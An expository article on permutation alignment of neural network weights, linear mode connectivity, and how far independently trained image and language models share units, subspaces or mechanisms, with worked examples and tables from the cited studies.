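# Permutation alignment as evidence that independently trained networks learn the same features

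## What is permutation alignment, and what would it mean for two networks to share features?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets to fit a body of data. The network computes in layers of units. A unit is a single neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a channel that applies one pattern detector across the whole image. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same design on the same data with different random seeds end with different weights.

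Their performance hardly differs, though. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Do such networks also represent the same features, meaning properties of the input such as a curve or a dog's ear?

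Permutation alignment is a way of comparing two networks by reordering the units of one, without changing what that network computes, so that they match the units of the other as well as possible. After such a reordering, researchers have often been able to average the weights of two separately trained networks and get a network that still works. Whether this shows that the two networks learned the same features in a different order depends on what "the same features" means and on some premises that are easy to miss.

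### Why the order of the units does not matter

Suppose network A has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Unit 1 applies ReLU to x1 and feeds the output with weight 2, while unit 2 applies it to x2 and feeds the output with weight −1. For positive inputs, A computes 2·x1 − x2. Network B is A with its two hidden units swapped, each keeping its own incoming and outgoing weights.

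| Network | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

A and B compute the same function, because B's output adds the same two terms in the other order. Each unit's outgoing weights have to move with it. If only the incoming weights were swapped, the input (3, 1) would give 2·1 − 3 = −1 instead of 5.

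The averaged network fails because both of its units compute an equal blend of x1 and x2. No later weight can separate the two, so the network returns 2 for both inputs. If we swap B's units back before averaging, the average is identical to A.

A network with one hidden layer can be written as W2·η(W1·x), where W1 holds the incoming weights, W2 holds the outgoing weights, and η is the nonlinear function. Let P be a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in every row and column, which reorders any list it multiplies. Replacing W1 with P·W1 and W2 with W2·Pᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged. Because η acts on each unit separately, reordering the units before applying η gives the same result as reordering them afterward, so W2·Pᵀ·η(P·W1·x) = W2·Pᵀ·P·η(W1·x) = W2·η(W1·x) (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Structural Symmetries*). Permutations get special treatment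 because rotating the layer before applying η does not generally give the same result as rotating it afterward.

A layer of n units has n! orderings, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that a modest network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent weight settings. Only the random seed determines which of them a run ends up in. Averaging the weights of two runs without first aligning their units will therefore almost certainly combine unrelated units.

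### The loss barrier and the conjecture of a single basin

Researchers measure the damage with the loss, the number that training pushes down and that is high when a network's answers are bad. Let θa and θb be the full lists of weights of two networks and L the loss. The loss barrier between them is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of: L(λθa + (1 − λ)θb) − (λL(θa) + (1 − λ)L(θb)).

As λ runs from 0 to 1, the first term gives the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The second term blends the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. In the small example, with squared error averaged over the two inputs in the table, A and B both have a loss of 0. The midpoint network's output is off by 3 on each input, which gives a loss of 9. No point on the line has a higher loss, so the barrier is 9. Swapping B's units back lowers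 the barrier to 0.

(Ainsworth and colleagues use an older definition, which subtracts the plain average of the two end losses. The two definitions agree when both networks have the same loss.)

The formula above and the conjecture that started this line of work both come from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps on small batches of data. The conjecture is that, in wide enough networks, most of the solutions this procedure finds can have their units reordered so that no barrier remains between any two solutions. If so, the many separate valleys that the loss landscape seems to have are nearly all copies of one valley, and the copies exist only because units have no natural order.

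At the time, the evidence for the conjecture was weak. Entezari and colleagues proved a version of it for untrained networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They could not search through the permutations for trained networks, so they compared the barriers between separate runs with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of a single run. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were strikingly similar. Ainsworth and colleagues later pointed out that the barriers could look just as similar if separate runs fell into many different valleys that no permutation can bring together. Testing the conjecture directly required a method for finding the permutations.

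### Three ways to find the permutation

*Git Re-Basin* supplied three such methods.

Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and records how strongly each unit responds to each input. Within each layer, it then pairs every unit of A with exactly one unit of B so that the summed squared difference between the responses of paired units is as small as possible. This is an assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly, and each layer can be solved independently of the others.

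Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the ordering of B's units that brings its weights as close as possible to A's, on the reasoning that two units with nearly the same incoming weights compute nearly the same thing. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best ordering for each layer depends on the others. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this joint problem is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, which makes an exact solution impractical. They instead hold all layers but one fixed, solve that layer as an assignment problem, move on to another, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes 3 seconds for the small network with 512 units per layer and a little over 3 minutes for the largest one they timed.

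The third method, the straight-through estimator, directly minimizes the loss at the midpoint instead of maximizing similarity. Permutations are discrete, so the method can't adjust them by gradient descent and keeps an auxiliary set of freely adjustable weights. At each step it finds the reordering of B closest to these weights, computes the loss halfway between that reordering and A, and updates the auxiliary weights as though they had not been rounded to a permutation. It gave the lowest barriers of the three methods but required by far the most computation.

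The first two methods match similar units, which produces a low barrier as a by-product, while the third is designed to produce a low barrier whether or not the matched units are similar. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching aligns the dominant directions of the two networks' weight matrices and that the straight-through estimator does not.

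Ainsworth and colleagues got their main result with weight matching. They trained pairs of ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcuts that skip layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When the layers were 32 times their usual width, matching reduced the barrier to close to zero, which no one had shown before for two independently trained ResNets. At the usual width, the barrier remained. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67% but did not eliminate it. They also reported failures, including for networks early in training and some small networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

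*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the result first held only for very wide networks with one kind of normalization, a step that rescales the activations inside a network. Later work extended it to other kinds of normalization, and then to transformers, the design behind language models, using a broader class of symmetries than reordering alone. Read literally, the conjecture requires a single reordering per network that works with every partner at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this from the weaker claim that each pair of networks has its own permutation, and finds that the existing evidence supported only the weaker claim.

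### From connected networks to shared features

This work began in optimization, with the question of why such a simple training procedure works so well. The interest in features comes from a different field, interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. That work is slow. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours of looking at individual units, and took most of its examples from a single image network, InceptionV1. If every new run learned different features, much of that work would have to be repeated for each new network.

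Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Li and colleagues had earlier called the same idea convergent learning. Olah and colleagues described their own evidence as anecdotal. It consisted mainly of detectors for curves and for places where fine detail borders on coarse, which turned up in several image networks of different design. They wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and study those. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds partial agreement between two models of program code. The concepts with dedicated circuitry carry over from one model to the other,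 but where and how the models process them does not.

Permutation alignment looks like just the evidence that the universality hypothesis lacked. The argument runs as follows.

1. Connection premise: once the units of B are in the right order, the loss barrier between A and B is close to zero.
2. Averaging premise: a network halfway between A and B can work only if each unit of A is averaged with a unit of B that does the same job.
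3. Representation premise: two units that do the same job represent the same feature.
4. Generality premise: what holds for the pairs tested holds for independently trained networks at large.

Therefore, independently trained networks learn the same features.

Experiments have confirmed the connection premise for wide networks on small image datasets. The averaging premise is less certain, and the argument depends mostly on it. Averaging the wrong units ruined the small network in the table, but that network has only two units and needs both. A layer 32 times its usual width has a lot of spare capacity, so two unrelated computations might fit in it side by side. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) chose permutations that keep the two networks' computations from interfering with each other, and still found low-loss paths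 after rescaling the outputs. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) needed no permutation at all when the networks were wide enough and the outputs were rescaled in the same way.

Olah and colleagues saw early that the representation premise has a weakness. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies will correlate strongly because they respond to many of the same photographs, but they are importantly different features. Some units also respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it is not clear what counts as its feature.

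The missing connection at ordinary width and the remaining barrier on ImageNet are reason enough for caution about generality. They do not show that those networks learned different features, because a search can miss a good permutation and there are too many candidates to rule out that one exists.

The argument also risks being circular. Ainsworth and colleagues motivate activation matching with the intuition that two models must learn similar features to do the same task. Bürgin and colleagues build their theory on the premise that separate runs often learn essentially the same features and differ mainly by a permutation. These are sensible working assumptions, but the success of a method that starts from shared features tests that assumption only if the method would have failed without them. The averaging premise takes for granted that it would have failed.

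### Four readings of "the same features"

What the argument would establish, if it succeeded, depends on what "the same features" means. People who say that two networks learned the same features may mean any of four things.

On the most literal reading, two networks share features if they have *the same units*. Network A has one unit for x1 and one for x2, and so does network B, perhaps in the other order. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses this reading when it looks for units whose activations correlate highly across five separately trained language models. A one-to-one pairing would confirm it if nearly all paired units responded almost identically to new inputs, and did so because of the same property of the input rather than two properties that tend to occur together.

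Or the networks may share *the same subspace along other axes*. Ignoring the ReLU, if B's two units hold x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, neither matches a unit of A. But half their sum is x1 and half their difference is x2, so the pair carries the same information as A's units. Li and colleagues' definition of convergent learning includes such cases, since it counts groups of units that span similar spaces as well as single units that match. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that linear relationships other than permutations connect the layers of separately trained networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and argues that features are universal only up to a rotation. To confirm that two networks are related this way, a rotation fitted on some inputs would have to turn one network's activations into the other's on new inputs, where no reordering does. How often this happens depends on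 whether features tend to lie along single units.

On a third reading, the networks hold *the same features packed differently*. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature was spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. Another training run might spread it over units that mostly detect something else. Pairing units would then fail, and rotating the whole layer could fail too, because a rotation preserves the angles between features and the two networks may pack them at different angles. Extracting each network's features separately would confirm this reading if the features matched one to one but the units did not.

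Finally, sharing features can mean using *the same mechanism*, where the two networks rely on the same properties of the input or run the same algorithm. *Git Re-Basin* contains a test case with two tiny hand-built networks, each with two hidden layers of two units. Both have to recognize points where x1 is negative and x2 is positive. One checks x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, the other checks them in reverse order, and both classify every point correctly. None of the four possible reorderings connects them. They rely on the same two properties but run the steps in a different order, so a claim that they share a mechanism has to state its level of detail. Confirming such a claim would take interventions, because similar behaviour is not enough. If the mechanism is shared, changing a given property of the input, or disabling corresponding steps inside the networks, should change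 both outputs in the same way. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how language models of several families judge which of two numbers is larger, and finds a consistent circuit within the Qwen family but qualitatively different ones elsewhere.

Permutation alignment pairs individual units, so it directly tests only the most literal of these readings. If the units matched closely, the subspace reading would also hold, since a reordering is a special case of a rotation. A poor match would not rule out the other three readings.

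## How many units in one network have a counterpart in another?

Researchers can test the most literal reading of "the same features" by running two networks on the same inputs and counting how many units in one have a close counterpart in the other.

Li and colleagues made the first count of matching units in 2015, using their four ImageNet classifiers of nearly equal accuracy. The classifiers follow the design of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet split some of its layers into two groups to fit them on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split because they wanted any grouping among the units to come from training.

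They recorded each unit's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set and correlated every unit of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. Correlation doesn't depend on how strongly a unit responds overall, which can differ widely between similar units. In conv2, one network's most active detector for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27.

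They then paired the units in two ways. *Matching* is one-to-one, like activation matching, and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. The mean correlation of its pairs is the permutation correlation. *Semi-matching* pairs each unit of the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, even if another unit already has that partner, so its total is never lower. Comparing the two helps to explain a poor match. If a unit has a low correlation even under semi-matching, no unit in the other network closely resembles it. If its correlation is low only under matching, a similar unit does exist but is paired with a different one.

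The two methods matched most units with the same partner. The best pairs had correlations near 1, and the image patches that activated them most looked almost alike. The worst had correlations near 0.3, even when each unit could be matched with any unit in the other network. For the pair of networks they examined in detail, Li and colleagues report the share of units in the first network whose correlation with every unit in the second was 0.5 or lower.

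| Layer | Units in the layer | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Approximate number of such units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

Most units in the first layer have a counterpart, but fewer than one in ten do in the fourth. Correlation only picks up linear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures dependence of any form between two units' activations. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. However, the examples they show come from conv1 and conv2, and the layers with the most unmatched units come later.

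### Six units against five

Where the two methods disagreed, matching often did much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may spend different numbers of units on the same job. One network might use six units to span a subspace of human faces, and the other only five. (The subspace that a group of units spans is the set of all responses one can produce by adding up theirs with various weights.)

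Suppose the five face units in the second network have responses u1 to u5, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Five of the six units in the first network have these same responses, and the sixth responds with the sum u1 + u2 + u3 + u4 + u5. The sixth unit carries no information that the second network lacks, since the second network's next layer can add up the five responses itself. But one-to-one matching pairs the five identical units with each other, so the sixth is matched with a leftover unit in the layer, probably one unrelated to faces, with a correlation near 0. The mean correlation for the six is then 5/6, or about 0.83, even though the two groups span the same subspace.

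Semi-matching lets the sixth unit share a partner, but the unit still counts as unmatched because its correlation with each of the five is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A unit that blends n uncorrelated units evenly has a correlation of 1/√n with each of them. Requiring a correlation above 0.5 therefore leaves every such blend of four or more units unmatched, even if those units together reproduce it exactly.

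To look for such blends, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. If one weight per unit were enough, the features would sit in single units, and if the map needed nearly all the weights, each feature would be spread across the layer. The map used an average of 4.7 units to predict a unit in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2, which is between these two cases.

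How much these figures mean depends on the prediction errors. With the harshest penalty, which presumably left the map almost no weights, the error was about 0.51 in both conv1 and conv2. In conv1, the map with 4.7 units per prediction reduced the error to 0.235, so a handful of units recovers much of what a unit in the other network does. In conv2, the error was still 0.372 with no penalty. A few units predict a conv2 unit about as well as the whole layer does, but neither predicts it well. In conv3 to conv5, the map did poorly with or without a penalty, for reasons the researchers said they did not fully understand. In conv5 it did slightly worse with no penalty than with the harshest one, which suggests a problem with the fitting and is little evidence about the networks.

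Li and colleagues concluded that small subspaces recur from run to run, but that the individual units that span them (the basis vectors) do not. The evidence for this is good in conv1, weaker in conv2 and absent in later layers. They did find some clusters with unequal numbers of units from the two networks. For example, when they clustered the conv2 units of both networks by correlation, one cluster for green objects held four units from one network and three from the other.

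### Do whole groups of units match?

If subspaces recur across networks, comparing groups of units should find matches that pairing single units misses. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tests for such matches. A group X in one network matches a group Y in another, within a tolerance ε, if each unit in X can be approximated by a weighted sum of the units in Y with an error of at most ε times the size of that unit's response, and each unit in Y can be approximated from X in the same way.

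Their algorithm finds the largest matching groups of units in a layer. It starts with all the units of both networks and removes any unit that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce. Each removal leaves fewer units for reproducing those in the other network, so the algorithm repeats the check until there is nothing more to remove. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

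Wang and colleagues trained five networks per setting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using two standard convolutional designs, ResNet and VGG. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, but the researchers attached little importance to this. Two accurate classifiers must give similar outputs, so their last layers have to agree, and the first layers have so few weights that their responses fill only a small space. Even in these layers, hardly any small groups of units matched.

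Much of the apparent contradiction with Li and colleagues comes from how strict this test is. Predicting a unit from a partner with a correlation of 0.5 leaves an error of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87 of the unit's own variation. A pair that barely passes the earlier threshold therefore fails at any tolerance much below 0.87, unless other units reduce the error. The deletions also compound. If every unit in a layer could be reproduced only to within 0.6 of its size and the tolerance were 0.5, the score would be zero, even though the networks would have a lot in common.

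Wang and colleagues ended by asking whether the fault lay in the assumption that networks learn similar representations or in their own measure. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) argues that the measure is at fault. A near-zero score still shows that no group of units closely reproduces a group in the other network. This rules out a clean one-to-one correspondence in those layers, since perfectly paired units would all have counted as matches.

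Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) raise a different objection in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. They write that most studies in this literature compare a handful of models on one dataset, with one measure, at a single point after training. Their study covers dozens of vision models and thousands of layer pairs. The objection certainly applies to the figures in the table above, which come from one pair of networks.

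### Language models have few matching units, and larger ones have proportionally fewer

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for counterparts across five runs of the language model GPT-2. The runs differed only in their random seed, to make conditions as favourable to shared units as possible. For every unit in one run, they found the most highly correlated unit anywhere in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

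With tens of thousands of candidates, some unit will always correlate fairly well with a given unit by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mixed the units of each layer at random, roughly as a rotation would, and used each unit's best correlation with these mixtures as a baseline. A unit's *excess correlation* is its best correlation with a real unit minus its best correlation with a random mixture, averaged over the four other runs. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

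In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, which is from another family of language models, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. An unlucky choice of runs does not explain these low shares, because a unit with a good counterpart in one run tends to have one in all of them. For the average unit, the best correlation in the most favourable of the four other runs was only 0.049 higher than in the least favourable.

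Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, count two units as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart in the entire other network, with no minimum correlation. Among other comparisons, they applied this rule to pairs of Pythia models of the same size but different seeds.

| Model size (parameters) | Units | Matched units after training | Share | Matched units before training |
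|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

The untrained networks show that the rule produces few matches without any learning. In trained networks, the number of matches grows roughly as the number of units to the power of 0.68. Doubling the number of units gives about 1.6 times as many matches, so the matched share falls by a fifth. Dravid and colleagues found the same kind of growth, with powers between 0.5 and 0.7, when they compared models from different families. Their language models had up to about 30 billion parameters and their vision models up to about 5 billion.

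In the 410-million-parameter model, the number of matches fell from 9,770 after the first 2 billion tokens of training to 3,787 after 21 billion, then recovered to around 5,200 from 52 billion onward. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that the share of units passing the 0.5 threshold in the small GPT-2 grew slowly, from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

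Why would larger networks share a smaller part of their units? Dravid and colleagues explain it by superposition: only some features get a unit nearly to themselves, and the rest have to overlap. Let w_r be the importance of the feature ranked r, and let s_r measure how cleanly the best single unit isolates it. The model assumes that a network with N units behaves as if it maximized

Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

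where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly blurred feature pays more than polishing a clean one. If importance falls off as r^(−β), with β greater than 1, the number of cleanly isolated features grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. The measured power of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5. Features that have a unit to themselves turn up again in the next run, while the others end up in mixtures that differ from run to run.

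This accounts for the curve well, and it also predicts that matched units become cleaner as networks grow, which Dravid and colleagues confirmed with several rough measures of selectivity. But the model assumes that separately trained networks share the same list of features, ranked in roughly the same order. It shows that a match rate of 5% is compatible with fully shared features, but not that the other 95% of units hold shared features in different mixtures, because units with unrelated features would also go unmatched.

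### What do the recurring units respond to?

In the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks, the units that recur detect edges at particular angles and blobs of colour. Some clusters in the second layer respond to green objects or to red and magenta ones.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for recurring units across eight vision models that differ in much more than their seeds. Five analyse images and were trained with class labels, captions or no labels. The other three generate images. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images, passed these through the analysing models, and kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's five closest counterparts. After they grouped units that respond alike, this gave around 50 shared concepts for a typical dataset, including heads, hands, shirts, contours, shading and skin tone. Fifty is small for models with thousands of units each, but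 it is hard to compare with the counts above because it counts concepts, not units.

In GPT-2, the most common kind of universal unit fires on one particular word or piece of a word. Gurnee and colleagues found units for 18 of the 26 letters. These units fire on the letter itself and more weakly on words that begin with it. One unit fires if the previous token contained a comma, and others track the position in the text, negation, plurals, or places in Canada or Japan. Near the end of the network, some universal units are easier to understand by their effect on the output. One of them makes the model more likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

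The shared units are usually inactive and occasionally fire very strongly, as a unit for one specific thing should. The activations of the other units follow something close to a bell curve, as expected from a sum of many unrelated signals. In larger models, the shared units become more specialized, and more of them respond to code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues used a single shared unit to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A unit that also fired on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

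The shared units also seem to matter out of proportion to their number. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, setting the universal units to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little, even though the others make up about 94% of the total. This second finding is surprising, and it comes from one small model. The first has more support, since Dravid and colleagues also found that removing the shared units sharply degraded performance.

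The units that recur across networks are mostly those that each represent one clear thing. They are good candidates for interpretation but a poor sample of what two networks have in common, because any method that pairs single units will miss features that don't have a unit of their own.

### Is a correlation threshold a fair test of "same feature"?

Gurnee and colleagues write that "there is no principled threshold" for calling a unit universal, and the choice greatly affects the result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 11.33% of units are universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. The choice of rule matters as much as the threshold. In models the size of Pythia-160M, 8.6% of units have a mutual closest counterpart, about seven times the share that passes Gurnee and colleagues' test.

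A correlation of 0.5 is also a loose standard for claiming that two units are the same, because one unit then accounts for a quarter of the other's variance. If one unit responds equally to cats and cars, and another responds equally to cats and boats, their correlation is exactly 0.5, provided that cats, cars and boats occur independently and vary equally. A unit that evenly blends four units of the other network also has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. The correlation therefore doesn't distinguish between two units that share half of what they represent and a unit whose content is all present in the other network but spread over four units.

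High correlations can also mislead, because they depend mostly on what is common in the data. *Rosetta Neurons* shows two matched units in different models that respond where a dog's tongue would normally be, in a picture where no tongue is visible. They may be detecting the usual surroundings of a tongue. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 units in a single model that all respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, and many other apparent duplicates, but very few units had duplicate weights. One possible explanation they give is that such units respond alike to a common feature and differently to rarer ones, which hardly affect the correlation.

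A better test uses inputs that separate the possible explanations. *Rosetta Neurons* does this for a pair of units that might have represented either hats or the colour red. The researchers started from several random points and searched for generated images on which both units responded in the same pattern. The images they found had the colour in common. Tests like this take more work than computing a correlation, and none of the counts above involved testing every pair this way.

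A threshold is therefore better at showing whether one unit could replace another than whether a feature is present in both networks. Permutation alignment depends on whether units can replace each other, because a permutation can't split a unit or combine several. It also has to give every unit a partner. In conv4 of Li and colleagues' networks, about 353 of the 384 units had no partner above 0.5 even when units were allowed to share partners, so any permutation pairs them with units that resemble them only loosely or not at all. Averaging the weights would then blend each of them with that partner.

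## What happens to internal features when aligned networks are averaged?

The average of two aligned networks can classify almost as well as either network, even though averaging should damage the deeper layers if the permutation pairs many units with only loosely similar partners. Most studies of such averages measured only their loss and accuracy. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined what the averaged networks' layers compute and found the best evidence that a low barrier reflects structure shared by the two original networks.

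### Averaging the weights also averages the activations

Let f_ℓ(θ) be the activations in layer ℓ of a network with weights θ, that is, the list of its units' responses to an input. Zhou and colleagues call this whole list the layer's features, though a single property of the input may be spread over many entries. Two networks with weights θa and θb have *layerwise linear feature connectivity* if, for every layer ℓ and every α from 0 to 1, some positive number c satisfies

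c · f_ℓ(αθa + (1 − α)θb) = α · f_ℓ(θa) + (1 − α) · f_ℓ(θb).

The left side gives the layer's activations in a network with blended weights, and the right side gives a blend of the two original networks' activations. If the property holds, both sides have the same pattern across the layer's units, though its overall strength may differ.

Networks do not generally behave like this. For the input (1, 3) in the first table, A and B both output −1 but the averaged network outputs 2, and no positive c turns 2 into −1.

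Zhou and colleagues tested the property with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations have the same pattern and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each test image, they compared the two sides of the equation at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In connected pairs, the similarity was close to 1 in nearly all layers, and c was usually close to 1 too. The activations of the two original networks were clearly less similar to each other, so the result can't be explained by both networks having the same activations to begin with.

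Zhou and colleagues obtained connected pairs of networks in two ways. They aligned some separately trained networks by permutation. They made the other pairs by spawning, which means training one network briefly, copying it, and finishing training the copies separately. The spawned pairs cover the wider range of designs, including VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but they are weak evidence about separate runs because the copies share their early training. The permuted pairs were fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, plus a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with layers 32 times the usual width. The researchers left VGG out of this group because permutation did not connect it.

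The property explains why accuracy stays high along the line. A classifier picks the class with the highest output. When both networks give the correct class the highest output, so does any weighted average of their outputs, and multiplying by a positive c does not change the order. The blended network can therefore misclassify only images that at least one of the originals misclassifies. If each original misclassifies at most a share ε of the test images, every network between them misclassifies at most 2ε.

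This proof uses only the last layer. Averaging the outputs of two good classifiers works whether or not they compute those outputs in the same way, so good accuracy at the midpoint is not by itself evidence of shared features. Any such evidence must come from the hidden layers.

### Two conditions that produce the property

Suppose the averaged network has correctly averaged the activations up to some layer. Write ha and hb for the activations that enter this layer in the two original networks, and Wa and Wb for the layer's weights. The averaged network applies (Wa + Wb)/2 to (ha + hb)/2, which gives

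¼ · (Wa·ha + Wb·hb + Wa·hb + Wb·ha).

In the first two terms, each network's weights act on its own activations. In the last two, they act on the other network's activations. *Commutativity* is the condition that these crossed terms add up to the same as the uncrossed ones:

Wa·ha + Wb·hb = Wa·hb + Wb·ha.

The expression then simplifies to ½ · (Wa·ha + Wb·hb), which is the average of what the two networks compute before the ReLU.

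Averaging carries through the ReLU only if the networks satisfy *weak additivity*, which means that applying the ReLU to the average of two paired units' values gives the same result as applying it to each value and then averaging. If the values are 3 and 1, both orders give 2. If they are 3 and −1, the ReLU of the average is 1, but the average of the ReLUs is 1.5. The condition holds exactly when the two values never have opposite signs, so paired units must switch on for the same inputs, except where one unit's value is exactly zero.

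Both networks receive the same image, so the argument can start at the first layer and continue to the last. Zhou and colleagues proved that the two conditions together imply the layerwise property with c = 1. In practice c differs slightly from 1, which they attribute to errors that accumulate because real networks meet the conditions only approximately.

Both conditions held closely in the connected pairs. The ReLU mismatch was close to zero compared with its value in the same pairs before alignment. The commutativity mismatch was negligible compared with the differences between the two networks' weights and between their activations, both of which were often large.

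How can commutativity hold between networks that differ this much? Rearranging the equation gives

(Wa − Wb) · (ha − hb) = 0.

The product of a matrix and a vector can be zero even when neither of them is. So the two networks can differ in both weights and activations, as long as both sets of weights give the same output when applied to the difference in activations. Zhou and colleagues' measurements therefore show that the networks are compatible, meaning that averaging them does little harm despite their differences, but not that they compute the same things.

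The product also suggests why the matching methods work. Weight matching is meant to shrink the first factor and activation matching the second, so Zhou and colleagues interpret both as ways of obtaining commutativity. A more direct method would be to search for the permutation that minimizes the product, but this problem is NP-hard.

As a further check on compatibility, the researchers fed activations from the early layers of one network into the later layers of another, with no trained map in between. For VGG-16, the error rose from about 7% in the intact networks to as much as 11.8% in the combined ones, though it was as low as 6.9% for some choices of where to join them. For ResNet-20, it rose from about 8.6% to between 9.0% and 13.4%. The later layers can evidently use the other network's activations, though at some layers the switch increases the error by more than half. But all of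 these pairs were spawned, so the result may not hold for networks trained independently.

The cosine test is easier to pass at the midpoint because c can take any value. If each network's weights produced zero output from the other's activations, the crossed terms would vanish and the layer would compute ¼ · (Wa·ha + Wb·hb), which is the right pattern at half the strength. Two unrelated computations running side by side would then have a cosine similarity of 1, with the strength halving again at each further layer. A c close to 1 is evidence against this in plain fully connected networks, but weaker evidence in networks with normalization, which restores the strength. The commutativity measurements are better evidence because they show that the crossed terms are about as large as the uncrossed ones.

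### Matched networks are still far apart

In their 2024 analysis of weight matching, Ito and colleagues found that it hardly brings the two sets of weights closer together, so a reduction in the first factor does not seem to explain commutativity. They measured the distance between the networks in five pairs per setting, before and after matching. The VGG11 networks were 4 times their usual width, and the ResNet20 networks were 16 times theirs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

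| Network and dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

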